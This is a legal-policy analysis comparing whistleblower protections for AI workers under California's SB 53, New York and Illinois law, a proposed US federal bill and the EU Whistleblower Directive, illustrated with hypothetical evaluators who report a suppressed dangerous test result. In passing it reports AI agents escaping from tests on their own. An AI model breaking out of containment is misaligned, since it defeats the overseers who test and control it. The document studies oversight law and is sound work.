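These conditions are hard to meet. In a hypothetical case from Bullock and Arnold, a company releases a model with weak safeguards and misdescribes its tests. The cyberattacks in the example would do tens of millions of dollars of damage, well short of $1 billion, so a warning would qualify only if the attacks could also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An employee might do better to report the misleading description of the tests as a breach of SB 53.

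To meet the damage threshold, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe in a material risk, not proof of what would happen. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that campaigns for transparency, therefore overstated the problem when she told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to meet it. But an evaluator who has found a dangerous ability may have no idea whether it could hurt 30 people or 300, and she has to decide whether to report before a court rules on whether her estimate was reasonable.

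SB 53 protects covered employees who warn about catastrophic risks before anything happens. The San Francisco Public Press also reported that the act protects most warnings only after someone has been hurt, but this seems to confuse catastrophic risks with critical safety incidents. Most critical safety incidents do require harm, but the act uses that term to determine which employees are covered, not which dangers they may report.

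### Who may receive the report

Section 1107.1 lets covered employees report to the Attorney General, a "federal authority", or certain people inside the company. It doesn't define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. Outside evaluators such as METR aren't on the list of recipients.

California's Office of Emergency Services isn't on the list either, although developers must send their own incident reports there. Section 1102.5 still protects an employee who tells that office about a breach of the law, because it covers reports to any government agency. If she tells the office about a danger that breaks no law, neither section protects her.

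Covered employees may use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Attorney General must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The caller has less protection after that, because the Attorney General may share the report with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. Before sharing it, the Attorney General must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but the act doesn't list risks to the caller. The act does exempt the report from public records requests.

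### Contracts and the anonymous channel

A developer may not make or enforce a contract, rule or policy that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports. It also may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting illegal activity under section 1102.5. The ban on enforcement is valuable because many employees signed their confidentiality agreements before 2026.

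SB 53 forbids contracts that "prevent" reports, which is weaker wording than in some older laws. The SEC's rule forbids companies to "impede" reports, and the nuclear rules forbid agreements that would even discourage them. An agreement that requires staff to notify the company's lawyers before talking to the state might discourage a report without preventing it. SB 53 also doesn't mention former employees, who are often the people with exit agreements.

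Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports of breaches and catastrophic dangers. They must:

- update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and on what the company has done
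- share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses

The quarterly rule makes it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint, since directors can't easily claim later that they knew nothing. But the act doesn't specify who must run the channel. If the company's lawyers run it, employees may doubt that it serves them, because the lawyers' duty is to the company. The act also doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report, which may be easy if only six people saw a test result.

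The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee may use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but to win a retaliation case under section 1107.1, she also needs reasonable cause for that belief. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore report through the official channel, lose her anonymity and have no claim if the company punishes her.

### Proving a case, and what it's worth

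SB 53 uses the contributing-factor test, with its high standard of proof for employers. The evaluator can also ask a court for a temporary order, such as one giving her back her job, before the full case is decided. She need only show reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and the court must consider whether her treatment would deter colleagues from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. Because retaliation cases can last for years, a temporary order could be the most valuable part of the act for her. However, it can't stop a developer from dismissing her for unrelated conduct, and employers usually give unrelated conduct as the reason for such dismissals, as OpenAI did in October.

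If she wins, the court may make the developer pay her legal fees. But section 1107.1 doesn't set out what damages she can recover or how long she has to sue, a gap that Tech Policy Press criticised soon after the act passed. The gap matters less if she reported a breach of the law, because she can also sue for damages under the general statute. If she reported a danger that didn't break the law, she would probably have to add a claim that her dismissal violated public policy, a type of claim California courts have long allowed.

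The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a developer that fails to publish a required document, but at most $10,000 from one that retaliates against the employee who reports the failure. For a large developer, the employee's own lawsuit is a greater risk than the state's penalty for retaliation.

The Attorney General must report every year to the governor and legislature on the disclosures from covered employees that he has reviewed. The first report is due on 1 January 2027. It must be anonymized and give only combined figures, so it may contain little detail if few people have come forward. It also won't show how many disclosures came from employees who aren't covered.

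### The example workers under SB 53

The evaluator tests models for dangerous abilities, so she should count as a covered employee if those abilities could cause a catastrophe. She reported that her employer had left a test result out of its safety report. SB 53 requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, so the omission may well have violated the law.

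The company could reply that a summary doesn't have to include every test. It could also say that it withheld the result to protect trade secrets or security, which the act allows. But it would then normally have had to describe and justify the omission in the published report. Either way, she doesn't have to be right about the breach, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe it happened.

| | Evaluator | Engineer on another team | Evaluator from an outside organisation |
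|---|---|---|---|
| **Employee of the developer?** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Covered employee under section 1107?** | Yes | No | No |
| **Reports a breach of SB 53 to the Attorney General** | Protected by sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 | Protected by section 1102.5 | No protection against the developer |
| **Reports a catastrophic but lawful danger to the Attorney General** | Protected by section 1107.1 | Not protected | Not protected |

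The evaluator meets section 1107.1's condition on recipients if the official she told works for the Attorney General. If he works for another state agency, her report to him counts only under section 1102.5, and only if she was reporting a breach. Her earlier report to her manager counts wherever the official works.

The engineer read the same result as the evaluator, but he isn't a covered employee because assessing risk isn't part of his job. SB 53 explicitly preserves his right under section 1102.5 to report violations of the law, so he has a good claim if the omission was illegal but none if it was only dangerous.

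The outside evaluator's claim against the developer fails even earlier, because she isn't its employee. Gitau and colleagues explain that people like her have a contract with their own organisation, not with the developer. She has some protection against her own employer, because a California appeals court held in *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013) that section 1102.5 can protect reports of wrongdoing by someone other than the employer. If her organisation dismissed her for reporting the developer's breach, to keep the developer happy, she could sue the organisation. But she could do nothing if the developer stopped working with the organisation.

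### How the bill got narrower

Earlier versions of SB 53 would have protected the outside evaluator if she were a contractor. They covered employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, covered the same groups. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and the expert group he then appointed also favoured protecting contractors.

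Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes, removed contractors and limited the special protection to safety staff. In its analysis, the Assembly committee attributed the narrowing to "opposition concerns" and noted that it left outside testers and auditors unprotected. Wiener's spokesman said the changes followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When asked why particular edits were made, Wiener said he couldn't recall the details.

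The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, had backed an early draft but called the narrowing "concerning". Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group and one of the bill's sponsors, defended it, arguing that if the law protected more people, more of them might use it unfairly against companies. He said his group also took developers' worries about trade secrets seriously.

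A narrower group might send better-informed reports. Concern about secrets is a less convincing reason to exclude contractors, because the act protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company. A contractor who tells the Attorney General about a test result exposes no more than an employee who does the same. A company's secrets are also safer when contractors can report lawfully than when their only realistic option is an anonymous leak to a newspaper.

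The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed any special rules. They argued that existing law already protected AI workers, that "danger" was too subjective a standard, and that researchers often disagree about what is risky. The concern about disagreement is fair, though the high thresholds partly address it. The argument about existing law is much weaker. The groups claimed that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of dangers to public health, but Section 806 covers fraud and breaches of SEC rules. They also cited California's protection for reports of unsafe working conditions, which would hardly help someone warning that a model could endanger the public.

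### New York: no special rules, wider protection

An early draft of New York's RAISE Act protected employees and contractors who reported dangers, according to the California committee. None of the ten section headings in the New York State Senate's text of the act, as amended in 2026, mentions whistleblowers. AI workers in New York will instead rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law.

New York's Section 740 used to protect only current employees who reported an actual violation that also endangered the public. Bloomberg Law's *New York Expands Whistleblower Law to Shield Contractors* (2021) describes the amendment that extended it to former employees and independent contractors. A worker now needs only a reasonable belief that the employer is breaking the law or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths required.

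If all three example workers moved to New York, the law would protect the evaluator and the engineer for reporting a danger even if it broke no law. It would also protect a freelance tester whom the developer hired directly. The employee of an outside testing organisation probably still couldn't sue the developer, because she is neither its employee nor its contractor. Workers in New York must normally try to notify their employer before they go to a public body, with exceptions such as imminent danger. The evaluator met this condition by telling her manager first.

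New York's broader whistleblower rules, which cover contractors, have applied to every private industry since January 2022, including banks and technology companies with many secrets to protect. This undermines the argument that protecting contractors is unworkable.

### Illinois, and California's auditors

Illinois copied California's approach more closely. SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, defines a covered employee in almost the same words as California's SB 53. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the act provides whistleblower protections and internal reporting processes for these employees, and amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of breaches. SB 315 itself creates no private right to sue, so a worker would presumably sue under the Whistleblower Act.

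Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, a year before developers' duties on safety frameworks and audits. An employee who finds in 2027 that her company is ignoring its own framework may therefore have no breach of those duties to report. She might not need one, because since 2025 the state's general Whistleblower Act has also protected employees who believe in good faith that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer outside the safety team could use that protection, as in New York.

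Employees of the auditors that California will register under AB 1405 can use section 1102.5 against their own employers. Suppose an audit firm tells an employee to approve a safety report that she believes breaks SB 53. She could report this to the Attorney General, and the firm could not lawfully dismiss her for reporting it. If she believed the report was accurate but the model was dangerous, section 1102.5 would not protect her. SB 53's special protection would not apply either, because she doesn't work for a frontier developer.

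## What would the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act change?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give AI workers the kind of federal protection that nuclear and finance workers already have. As of early December 2026, neither chamber of Congress has passed the bill (S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House). It would protect contractors and people outside safety teams, whom California's SB 53 leaves out of its special protection. Its weakest part is the wording on dangers that break no law.

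### Where the bill stands

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. But Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026) showed no action after the referral as of June 2026.

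In late September, Grassley tried to bypass the committee by seeking unanimous consent, Legal 500 reports. The attempt failed, but Legal 500 does not say who objected or why. The objection may never have been public, because senators often stop such requests by telling their party leaders in advance that they will object. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators from both parties blocking similar requests before the election recess, including ones on children's online safety and a new fraud division at the Justice Department.

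This attempt is separate from the one on 16 September, when Senator Rand Paul objected to John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. That bill would require developers to build a way to shut down advanced models, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), and does not concern whistleblowers.

Like the FRONTIER Act, the whistleblower bill lapses in January. Its prospects may improve then, because Democrats will control the committees and the bill has had sponsors from both parties from the start. Whistleblower protection could also pass as part of a larger AI law. Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to protect whistleblowers.

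### What a worker could report

The bill protects reports about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

The Act defines an AI security vulnerability as a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or otherwise. Suppose an engineer finds the weights of her company's best model on a server that hundreds of people can open. She can report this even if nobody has stolen anything. The definition doesn't cover a model that breaks out of a test by itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July, because no person acquires the model. It also excludes the weights of a model that is no longer state of the art, even if the model is still dangerous.

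An AI violation is one of two things:

- a violation of any federal law "related to or committed during the development, deployment, or use" of AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

Neither requires a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, unlike SB 53's rule on dangers that break no law.

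A worker can be wrong about the facts and still have protection if she "reasonably believes" she is reporting a vulnerability or violation. Luskin describes the condition as acting in good faith, but the bill's wording is stricter. A sincere employee who relied on a rumour she could easily have checked might not qualify.

### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It defines an employer as almost anyone in business who pays such a person for work, so it would apply to a hospital or a bank that uses AI as well as to frontier developers. Its definition of AI is also very broad, but excludes common products with AI built in, such as word processors.

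A worker could report within the company to a supervisor or to a colleague whom she reasonably believes can investigate or fix the problem. She could also report to the US Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill names Congress explicitly, whereas SB 53 uses the undefined term "federal authority", which may not include Congress. The bill doesn't specify that an agency must be federal, so a state attorney general's office may well count.

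The bill would not protect disclosures to journalists or outside researchers. For example, an OpenAI employee who told METR about a danger could not rely on the bill, even if METR was investigating the company at the time.

The bill also protects workers who testify or help with an official investigation. Unlike the nuclear law, it does not explicitly protect a worker who refuses an illegal order.

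### From complaint to court

A worker who suffers retaliation would file a complaint with the Labor Department. If the department did not make a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury trial.

For complaints to the Labor Department, the bill uses the procedure in 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), a law that protects airline workers. That law gives them 90 days to file, half as long as the nuclear law and Sarbanes-Oxley allow. The bill sets no deadline of its own for these complaints, and the six-year limit that commentators usually mention applies only to the lawsuit.

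The deadline for suing is also unclear. The bill bars a lawsuit brought more than six years after the retaliation *or* more than three years after the worker knew, or should have known, the important facts. It also bars any lawsuit after ten years. Gitau and colleagues, whose analysis the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) published in July 2026, take the deadline to be the later of the two dates, up to ten years. Read literally, however, the bill applies both limits, so the deadline is the earlier date. The best argument for the later date is that a ten-year limit would have no purpose if nobody could sue after six.

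Suppose the bill were law, and a company dismissed an evaluator on 1 March 2027 for reasons she knew immediately:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Last day to complain to the Labor Department | 30 May 2027 |
| If she files that day and gets no decision, she can sue from late November | 2027 |
| Last day to sue, if the earlier limit applies | 1 March 2030 |
| Last day to sue, if the later limit applies | 1 March 2033 |

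If she had read only that she had six years and waited until the summer of 2027 to look for a lawyer, she would probably have lost her claim, because she must go through the Labor Department before she can go to court. Congress could fix this by writing a 180-day deadline into the bill. AIWI's amendments don't include this change, though it may be the simplest improvement.

The department would apply the contributing-factor test. The procedure the bill borrows also lets the department order a company to reinstate a worker as soon as it finds reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, although federal courts have disagreed over whether they can enforce these early orders. A worker who wins would get her job back at the same seniority, along with double back pay with interest, compensation and legal fees.

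Under the bill, no contract can waive these rights, and an employer can't force a worker into arbitration or mediation before she seeks relief. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) says restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI workers from going to the government, which is the problem that prompted the bill. But the bill doesn't forbid companies from asking workers to sign such agreements, which can silence them even when unenforceable.

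### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" means the bill covers some dangers even when no law has been broken. Suppose a model can help someone sabotage a city's water supply, no law forbids releasing it, and managers ignore the engineer who discovered this. The company has still failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, so the bill would protect the engineer for reporting it to Congress or a regulator.

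The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, and courts have interpreted it for more than thirty years. That act has no condition about the employer's response to the danger. Gitau and colleagues argue that adding one creates a "double evidentiary burden", because a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so employers could cite even a superficial one as a defence.

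The argument about the burden is slightly overstated, because the worker needs only a reasonable belief, not proof, that the danger was real and the response inadequate. Still, her belief about the response may be much harder to support than her belief about the danger. An evaluator knows what her test found, but she may not know whether a security team is already working on the problem.

Timing is a more serious problem. Suppose the evaluator finds the danger on Monday morning and tells her manager an hour later. The company hasn't had a chance to respond, let alone failed to, so if it fires her on Tuesday, it can argue that she never reported an AI violation. A court might read the bill generously and protect her anyway, but the text gives the company a decent argument. If that argument succeeded, the bill would give the least protection to employees who raise problems internally and at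 once, as companies ask them to.

Ryan Beiermeister's case raises the same difficulty. OpenAI dismissed her in January after she opposed an adult mode for ChatGPT, but denies that her objections were the reason. Even if they were, the company had not released the product when she objected, so under the Act she would have had to argue that going ahead with the plan was already an inappropriate response to the danger.

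There is a reasonable case for some condition of this kind. Nearly every frontier model poses some danger, and developers describe many of these dangers in published reports. Without any condition on the company's response, an employee could send a regulator a risk that the company had already disclosed and was handling well, and then claim protection from dismissal. But the harm seems fairly small, since the report would waste an official's time and the company could still dismiss the employee for poor work if it could prove that this was the reason.

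AIWI wants to delete the condition. A compromise would delete it only for internal reports. A worker could then tell her manager about a danger straight away, but would need some reason to think the company was mishandling it before she went to the government. Complete deletion is simpler, though, and would match New York's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of a substantial and specific danger regardless of how the employer responded.

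### The proposed amendments

Gitau and colleagues support the bill and propose several other changes to it.

| Subject | The bill now | AIWI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaches of law** | Federal law only | Add state laws on AI |
| **Outside evaluators** | No protection against the developer | Cover anyone given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement |
| **Illegal orders** | No explicit right to refuse | Protect refusal |
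| **Equity** | Not mentioned | Count it in double back pay |
| **Visas** | Not mentioned | Treat withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation; let the worker stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the case continues |
| **Timing** | The worker must show that her report contributed | Presume retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days |
| **Contracts** | Waivers have no effect | Forbid contracts that discourage reports |
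| **Penalties** | None | Up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation for organisations and $10,000 for individuals; prison for deliberate retaliation |
| **Going public** | No protection | Protect it as a last resort |

Without the state-law amendment, the federal bill could leave a worker who reports a breach of SB 53 unprotected, because that breach may not violate any federal law. Congress may hesitate to make the Labor Department interpret state statutes, but the department would normally have to decide only whether the worker reasonably believed she was reporting a breach.

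Equity makes a large difference to what a worker can recover. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44–57% is equity. If half of it is equity, an engineer who is out of work for a year loses about $278,500 in salary. Double back pay on the salary alone is

2 × $278,500 = $557,000

This only replaces what she would have earned anyway. If equity counts, she gets about $1.1 million, but courts disagree on whether it does. A California appeals court held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages. A worker could still claim lost shares as ordinary damages, but judges may find the amount too speculative.

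For some workers, the right to stay in the country matters more than money. An engineer on an employer-sponsored H-1B visa usually has about 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave. A Labor Department investigation can easily take longer. Under AIWI's proposal, she would have to give the Department of Homeland Security credible evidence that she was losing her status because of retaliation, but she wouldn't have to win her case first. This amendment is probably the hardest to pass because it would turn part of an employment bill into an immigration bill.

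The 90-day presumption, which California already has, would change less than it seems to, because suspicious timing can already be enough under the contributing-factor test to make the employer explain itself. The presumption would mainly help a worker who has no other evidence. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister within weeks of her objections and says that almost no one can prove it was retaliation. If the law protected her objections, a presumption would have made OpenAI produce evidence for its explanation.

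### The case against such a broad law

Paul objected to the kill switch bill because AI is spreading throughout the economy, so a rule for "AI" could apply to doctors' prescription software. His objection applies at least as strongly to the whistleblower bill, which covers violations of *any* federal law committed during the use of AI. These could include a builder's false tax return that a chatbot helped write. An employee who reported that return would get double back pay if his employer retaliated, while a colleague who reported an identical return prepared by hand might get nothing under this bill. Congress could avoid this inconsistency by covering only violations in which AI contributed to the harm. The lawful-danger rule could apply to any industry without this problem because it already requires a danger from AI.

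Companies also worry about trade secrets. The bill as introduced handles this fairly well, because it protects only reports to officials or people inside the company, and only if the worker's act was "lawful". An employee who copied a model's weights to prove they were easy to steal would probably lose her protection.

The word "lawful" could leave honest workers unprotected too. The federal trade-secret immunity may not cover an engineer who gives a regulator secret test results to show a danger that isn't illegal. His employer could then argue that the disclosure was unlawful, so the bill doesn't protect him. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

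National security is a better argument against AIWI's proposal on going public than against the bill itself. The proposal would protect a worker who speaks to the press, other researchers or the public if one of three conditions holds:

- she has already reported the problem, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time
- she reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health
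- she reasonably believes that reporting through official channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or to someone concealing evidence

Gitau and colleagues exclude classified information, but much of the dangerous information at a frontier developer isn't classified. A worker who told a newspaper that the company kept its best model on a badly protected server could help thieves steal it. Someone who published the prompts that made a model explain how to grow a pathogen could cause the harm she feared. The proposal would be safer if it also excluded unfixed security flaws and technical details that others could use to cause harm. A worker could still tell the public that the company had ignored a serious warning.

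The futility condition is also too easy to meet. After the October 2026 dismissals, many OpenAI employees could reasonably say they feared retaliation, so the exception might cover most reports by the company's employees.

Employers would also face more weak claims. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could report a danger a week before the dismissal and rely on the 90-day presumption. He would still need a reasonable belief in the danger, and the company could use earlier records of his poor work in its defense. Under the procedure the bill borrows from airline law, the Labor Department can make a worker who brings a frivolous complaint pay up to $1,000 towards the employer's legal fees, which would do little to deter someone earning half a million dollars a year. But weak claims would rarely succeed, judging by how few workers win Sarbanes-Oxley cases at the department.

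As introduced, the bill would cost a company very little unless it retaliates. Under the penalties AIWI proposes, a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined $500 million for dismissing one evaluator. The fine for retaliation should be large enough for a company that rich to notice, but a maximum this high could push it to settle claims it should contest, or to keep an incompetent employee in a job that affects safety. A much lower maximum would still get its directors' attention.

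### The example workers under the bill

| Worker | Bill as introduced | With AIWI's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator in California** | Protected if she reasonably believed that the company had broken federal law or mishandled a danger | Also protected for reporting a breach of SB 53 or the danger itself |
| **Engineer on another team** | Same as the evaluator | Same as the evaluator |
| **Evaluator from an outside organisation** | Protected against her own employer, but not the developer | Probably protected against both |
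| **Evaluator in Paris or London** | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |

If the evaluator's employer had released the model without fixing the problem, hiding the test result would be strong evidence that it had failed to respond appropriately. But if it had quietly blocked the dangerous ability before release and left out the result to avoid embarrassment, it would have dealt with the danger, and the omission might break only SB 53. The federal bill would then not protect the evaluator unless the omission also broke a federal law, for example by deceiving customers or investors. The state-law amendment would protect her even if the omission broke only SB 53.

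The bill would protect her report to her manager, and probably her report to the state official too. AIWI wants the bill to list state regulators and attorneys general, which would remove the doubt. She was dismissed five weeks after she went to the official, well within the proposed 90 days. She could also sue under California law, because the bill has no clause overriding state whistleblower protections.

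The engineer who came across the result in a shared folder would gain the most from the bill. It could protect him if he reported a danger that breaks no law, and California's laws do not protect him in that case.

The bill as introduced would change little for the outside evaluator. Her organisation couldn't dismiss her for telling a regulator about the developer, but the developer could still stop working with the organisation. AIWI would extend protection to organisations as well as individuals, and would define "employer" to include any entity that can influence the evaluator's work under a written contract. That would let her organisation challenge the developer's decision. But an unpaid partner has no back pay to double, so a court would have to use its power to order "any other appropriate remedy", perhaps by making the developer restore access to the model.

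Neither version is likely to protect the evaluator in Paris or London. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and neither the bill nor the amendments mention workers abroad. She would have to rely on the law of the country where she works.

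## What protection do AI workers have in the EU and the UK?

The EU protects workers who report breaches of the AI Act under a general whistleblower law, which each member state has had to write into its own legislation. This law covers more people than the UK's does and requires them to prove less. The UK has no AI act, but its whistleblower law covers dangers to health and safety even when they break no rule, a situation EU law handles less well.

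### How the AI Act borrows an older law

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), to people who report infringements of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces the text.

This link took effect on 2 August 2026. Until then, the Directive did not automatically protect such people from retaliation, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that workers who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach had no legal protection from their employer. But the Directive already covered several related subjects, including product safety, consumer protection and personal data. Before August, an engineer could therefore have relied on it when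 reporting that a chatbot was leaking medical records, but probably not when reporting that her company had skipped its systemic-risk tests.

The date still matters for some workers because the Directive requires them to have had reasonable grounds to believe, when they reported, that the information fell within its scope. Someone who reported a breach of the AI Act in July and lost her job in September may have no claim under the Directive.

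By postponing the high-risk rules, the Digital Omnibus also postponed when workers can report breaches of them. The Commission's proposal did not change Article 87 itself, and the main changes in the final law are to other provisions. A tester who finds in early 2027 that a recruitment tool marks women down can't yet report a breach of the high-risk rules, though she may be able to report sex discrimination under national law. The Directive also covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", which could help her if the company clearly intends to keep selling the tool unchanged after the rules start in December 2027.

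### Whom the Directive covers, and for what

The Directive covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees, whatever their job. It also covers people who have left, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. It protects "facilitators", who help a worker make a report, and colleagues and relatives who could suffer because of one.

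The Directive protects outside evaluators much better than any of the American laws do. It covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and they may report on any organisation they deal with through their work. It also protects the organisations that whistleblowers work for, and its list of forbidden retaliation includes cancelling a contract for goods or services. So if a developer cancelled a testing organisation's contract because one of its evaluators had reported the developer to the AI Office, the organisation itself could have a claim.

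The report must concern a breach, which the Directive defines as something that is unlawful or defeats the purpose of the rules. The second half of that definition could be useful in AI. For example, if a developer divided one training run into two on paper so that each stayed under the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, an employee could report this as defeating the threshold's purpose, even if it turned out to be technically legal.

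The Directive doesn't cover a danger that neither breaks a rule nor defeats a rule's purpose. This gap is narrower than it would be in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks, so ignoring a serious danger is often a breach in itself. Unreleased models are the difficult cases. Article 2(8) of the act, in the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. An employee who reports that a model escaped from a test might therefore be reporting something the act doesn't regulate. However, she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the act applies. A Commission official argued in October that it does once an escaped model affects the EU market, so a worker who shared that view would probably have such grounds.

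### From an internal report to going public

The EU requires companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel that keeps the worker's identity confidential. Companies with 50 to 249 workers may share the staff who receive and investigate reports. Governments are supposed to encourage workers to report internally first where that is safe and likely to work, but a worker may go straight to a regulator without losing protection.

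Suppose an employee reports a breach to her company on 1 March 2027, and neither the company nor the regulator does anything useful:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| The company acknowledges her report (7 days) | 8 March |
| The company tells her what it is doing about it (3 months) | 8 June |
| She goes to the regulator the next day, and it acknowledges her report (7 days) | 16 June |
| The regulator tells her what it is doing (3 months, or 6 in justified cases) | 16 September or 16 December |

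She can then go public and keep her protection. Reaching that point could take more than nine months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model she was worried about. Going directly to the regulator would save her about three months.

The Directive lets a worker go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. She can also skip the regulator if she reasonably believes that reporting to it would expose her to retaliation or is unlikely to get the breach dealt with, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence. These exceptions resemble those Gitau and colleagues want to add to the American bill, so Europe offers some evidence about whether such a rule is workable. The European version is narrower because it applies only to breaches, so an employee who tells a newspaper about a danger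 that breaks no law can't rely on the Directive.

### Proof, secrets and remedies

A worker who goes to court has to show that she made a report and suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Unlike California's presumption, this one has no 90-day limit. The worker also has to show less than under the contributing-factor test, which requires her to first produce some evidence connecting the report with the dismissal.

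The Directive also protects workers from claims that they broke a confidentiality agreement or disclosed a trade secret, as long as they reasonably believed they had to share the information to reveal the breach. An evaluator who sends a regulator the log of one failed test should meet that condition. If she also sends the model's weights, she probably won't, because the regulator doesn't need them to see that the result is missing. The immunity also covers how she obtained the information, unless that was itself a crime, such as hacking into a colleague's account.

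No contract can waive these rights. Governments must provide full compensation and access to temporary court orders, and must penalise employers who retaliate and anyone who knowingly makes a false report.

### Twenty-seven national versions

A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, so a worker normally sues under her own country's statute. The Directive sets a minimum, and some countries have gone well beyond it. France's law, known as Sapin II, also protects people who report a "threat or harm to the general interest", which can include a danger that breaks no rule. Germany's law covers only reports that fit its list of offences and subjects. Each country decides whether companies and regulators must follow up anonymous reports, but a worker who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same protection as anyone else.

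Most EU governments missed the 17 December 2021 deadline to pass laws implementing the Directive, and in January 2022 the Commission began proceedings against 24 of the 27. Poland's law took effect only in September 2024. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered five countries to pay penalties for the delay, including €34 million for Germany. Every country now has a law, but these delays are a reason to check whether a particular country's law has been updated to cover the AI Act. Article 87 of the Act applies directly, but most of the Directive's provisions are instructions to governments, and a worker generally can't enforce those against a private company. If her country's law omitted the AI Act, she would have to persuade a judge to interpret it broadly enough to cover the Act.

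### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the tool is for people with a professional connection to a company that the office supervises. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, reports can concern banned practices, transparency, high-risk systems or general-purpose models. The wider public can use a separate complaints tool but must give their names.

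A whistleblower can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. She gets a secure inbox through which the office can ask her questions without learning who she is. eucrim reports that the office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. It should report back on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

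The inbox has an advantage over an anonymous letter because the office can reply. If the evaluator writes only that "a dangerous result is missing", the office can ask which test it was and then demand that specific result from the company. But encryption can't conceal her identity if only a few colleagues saw the result, so the office should ask the company for several test results at once.

The office can't give her job back or award her compensation, since only national courts and authorities can do that. Reporting to the office counts as reporting to a regulator under the Directive, so she has the same protection as if she had gone to a French authority. The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures for how many people have used it, how many reports led to investigations, or how quickly the office replied. Even yearly totals would help workers judge whether anyone acts on these reports,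 and would reveal very little about who sent them.

### The evaluator in Paris

In Paris, the evaluator reports the missing test result to her manager and then to the AI Office, and her employer dismisses her.

If the company also omitted the result from the documents that the AI Act requires, she has reported a breach. If it omitted the result only from a voluntary report, her case under the Directive is weaker, though she might argue that the company had misled consumers. This distinction matters much less under French law, because a hidden result about a dangerous model could well be a threat to the general interest.

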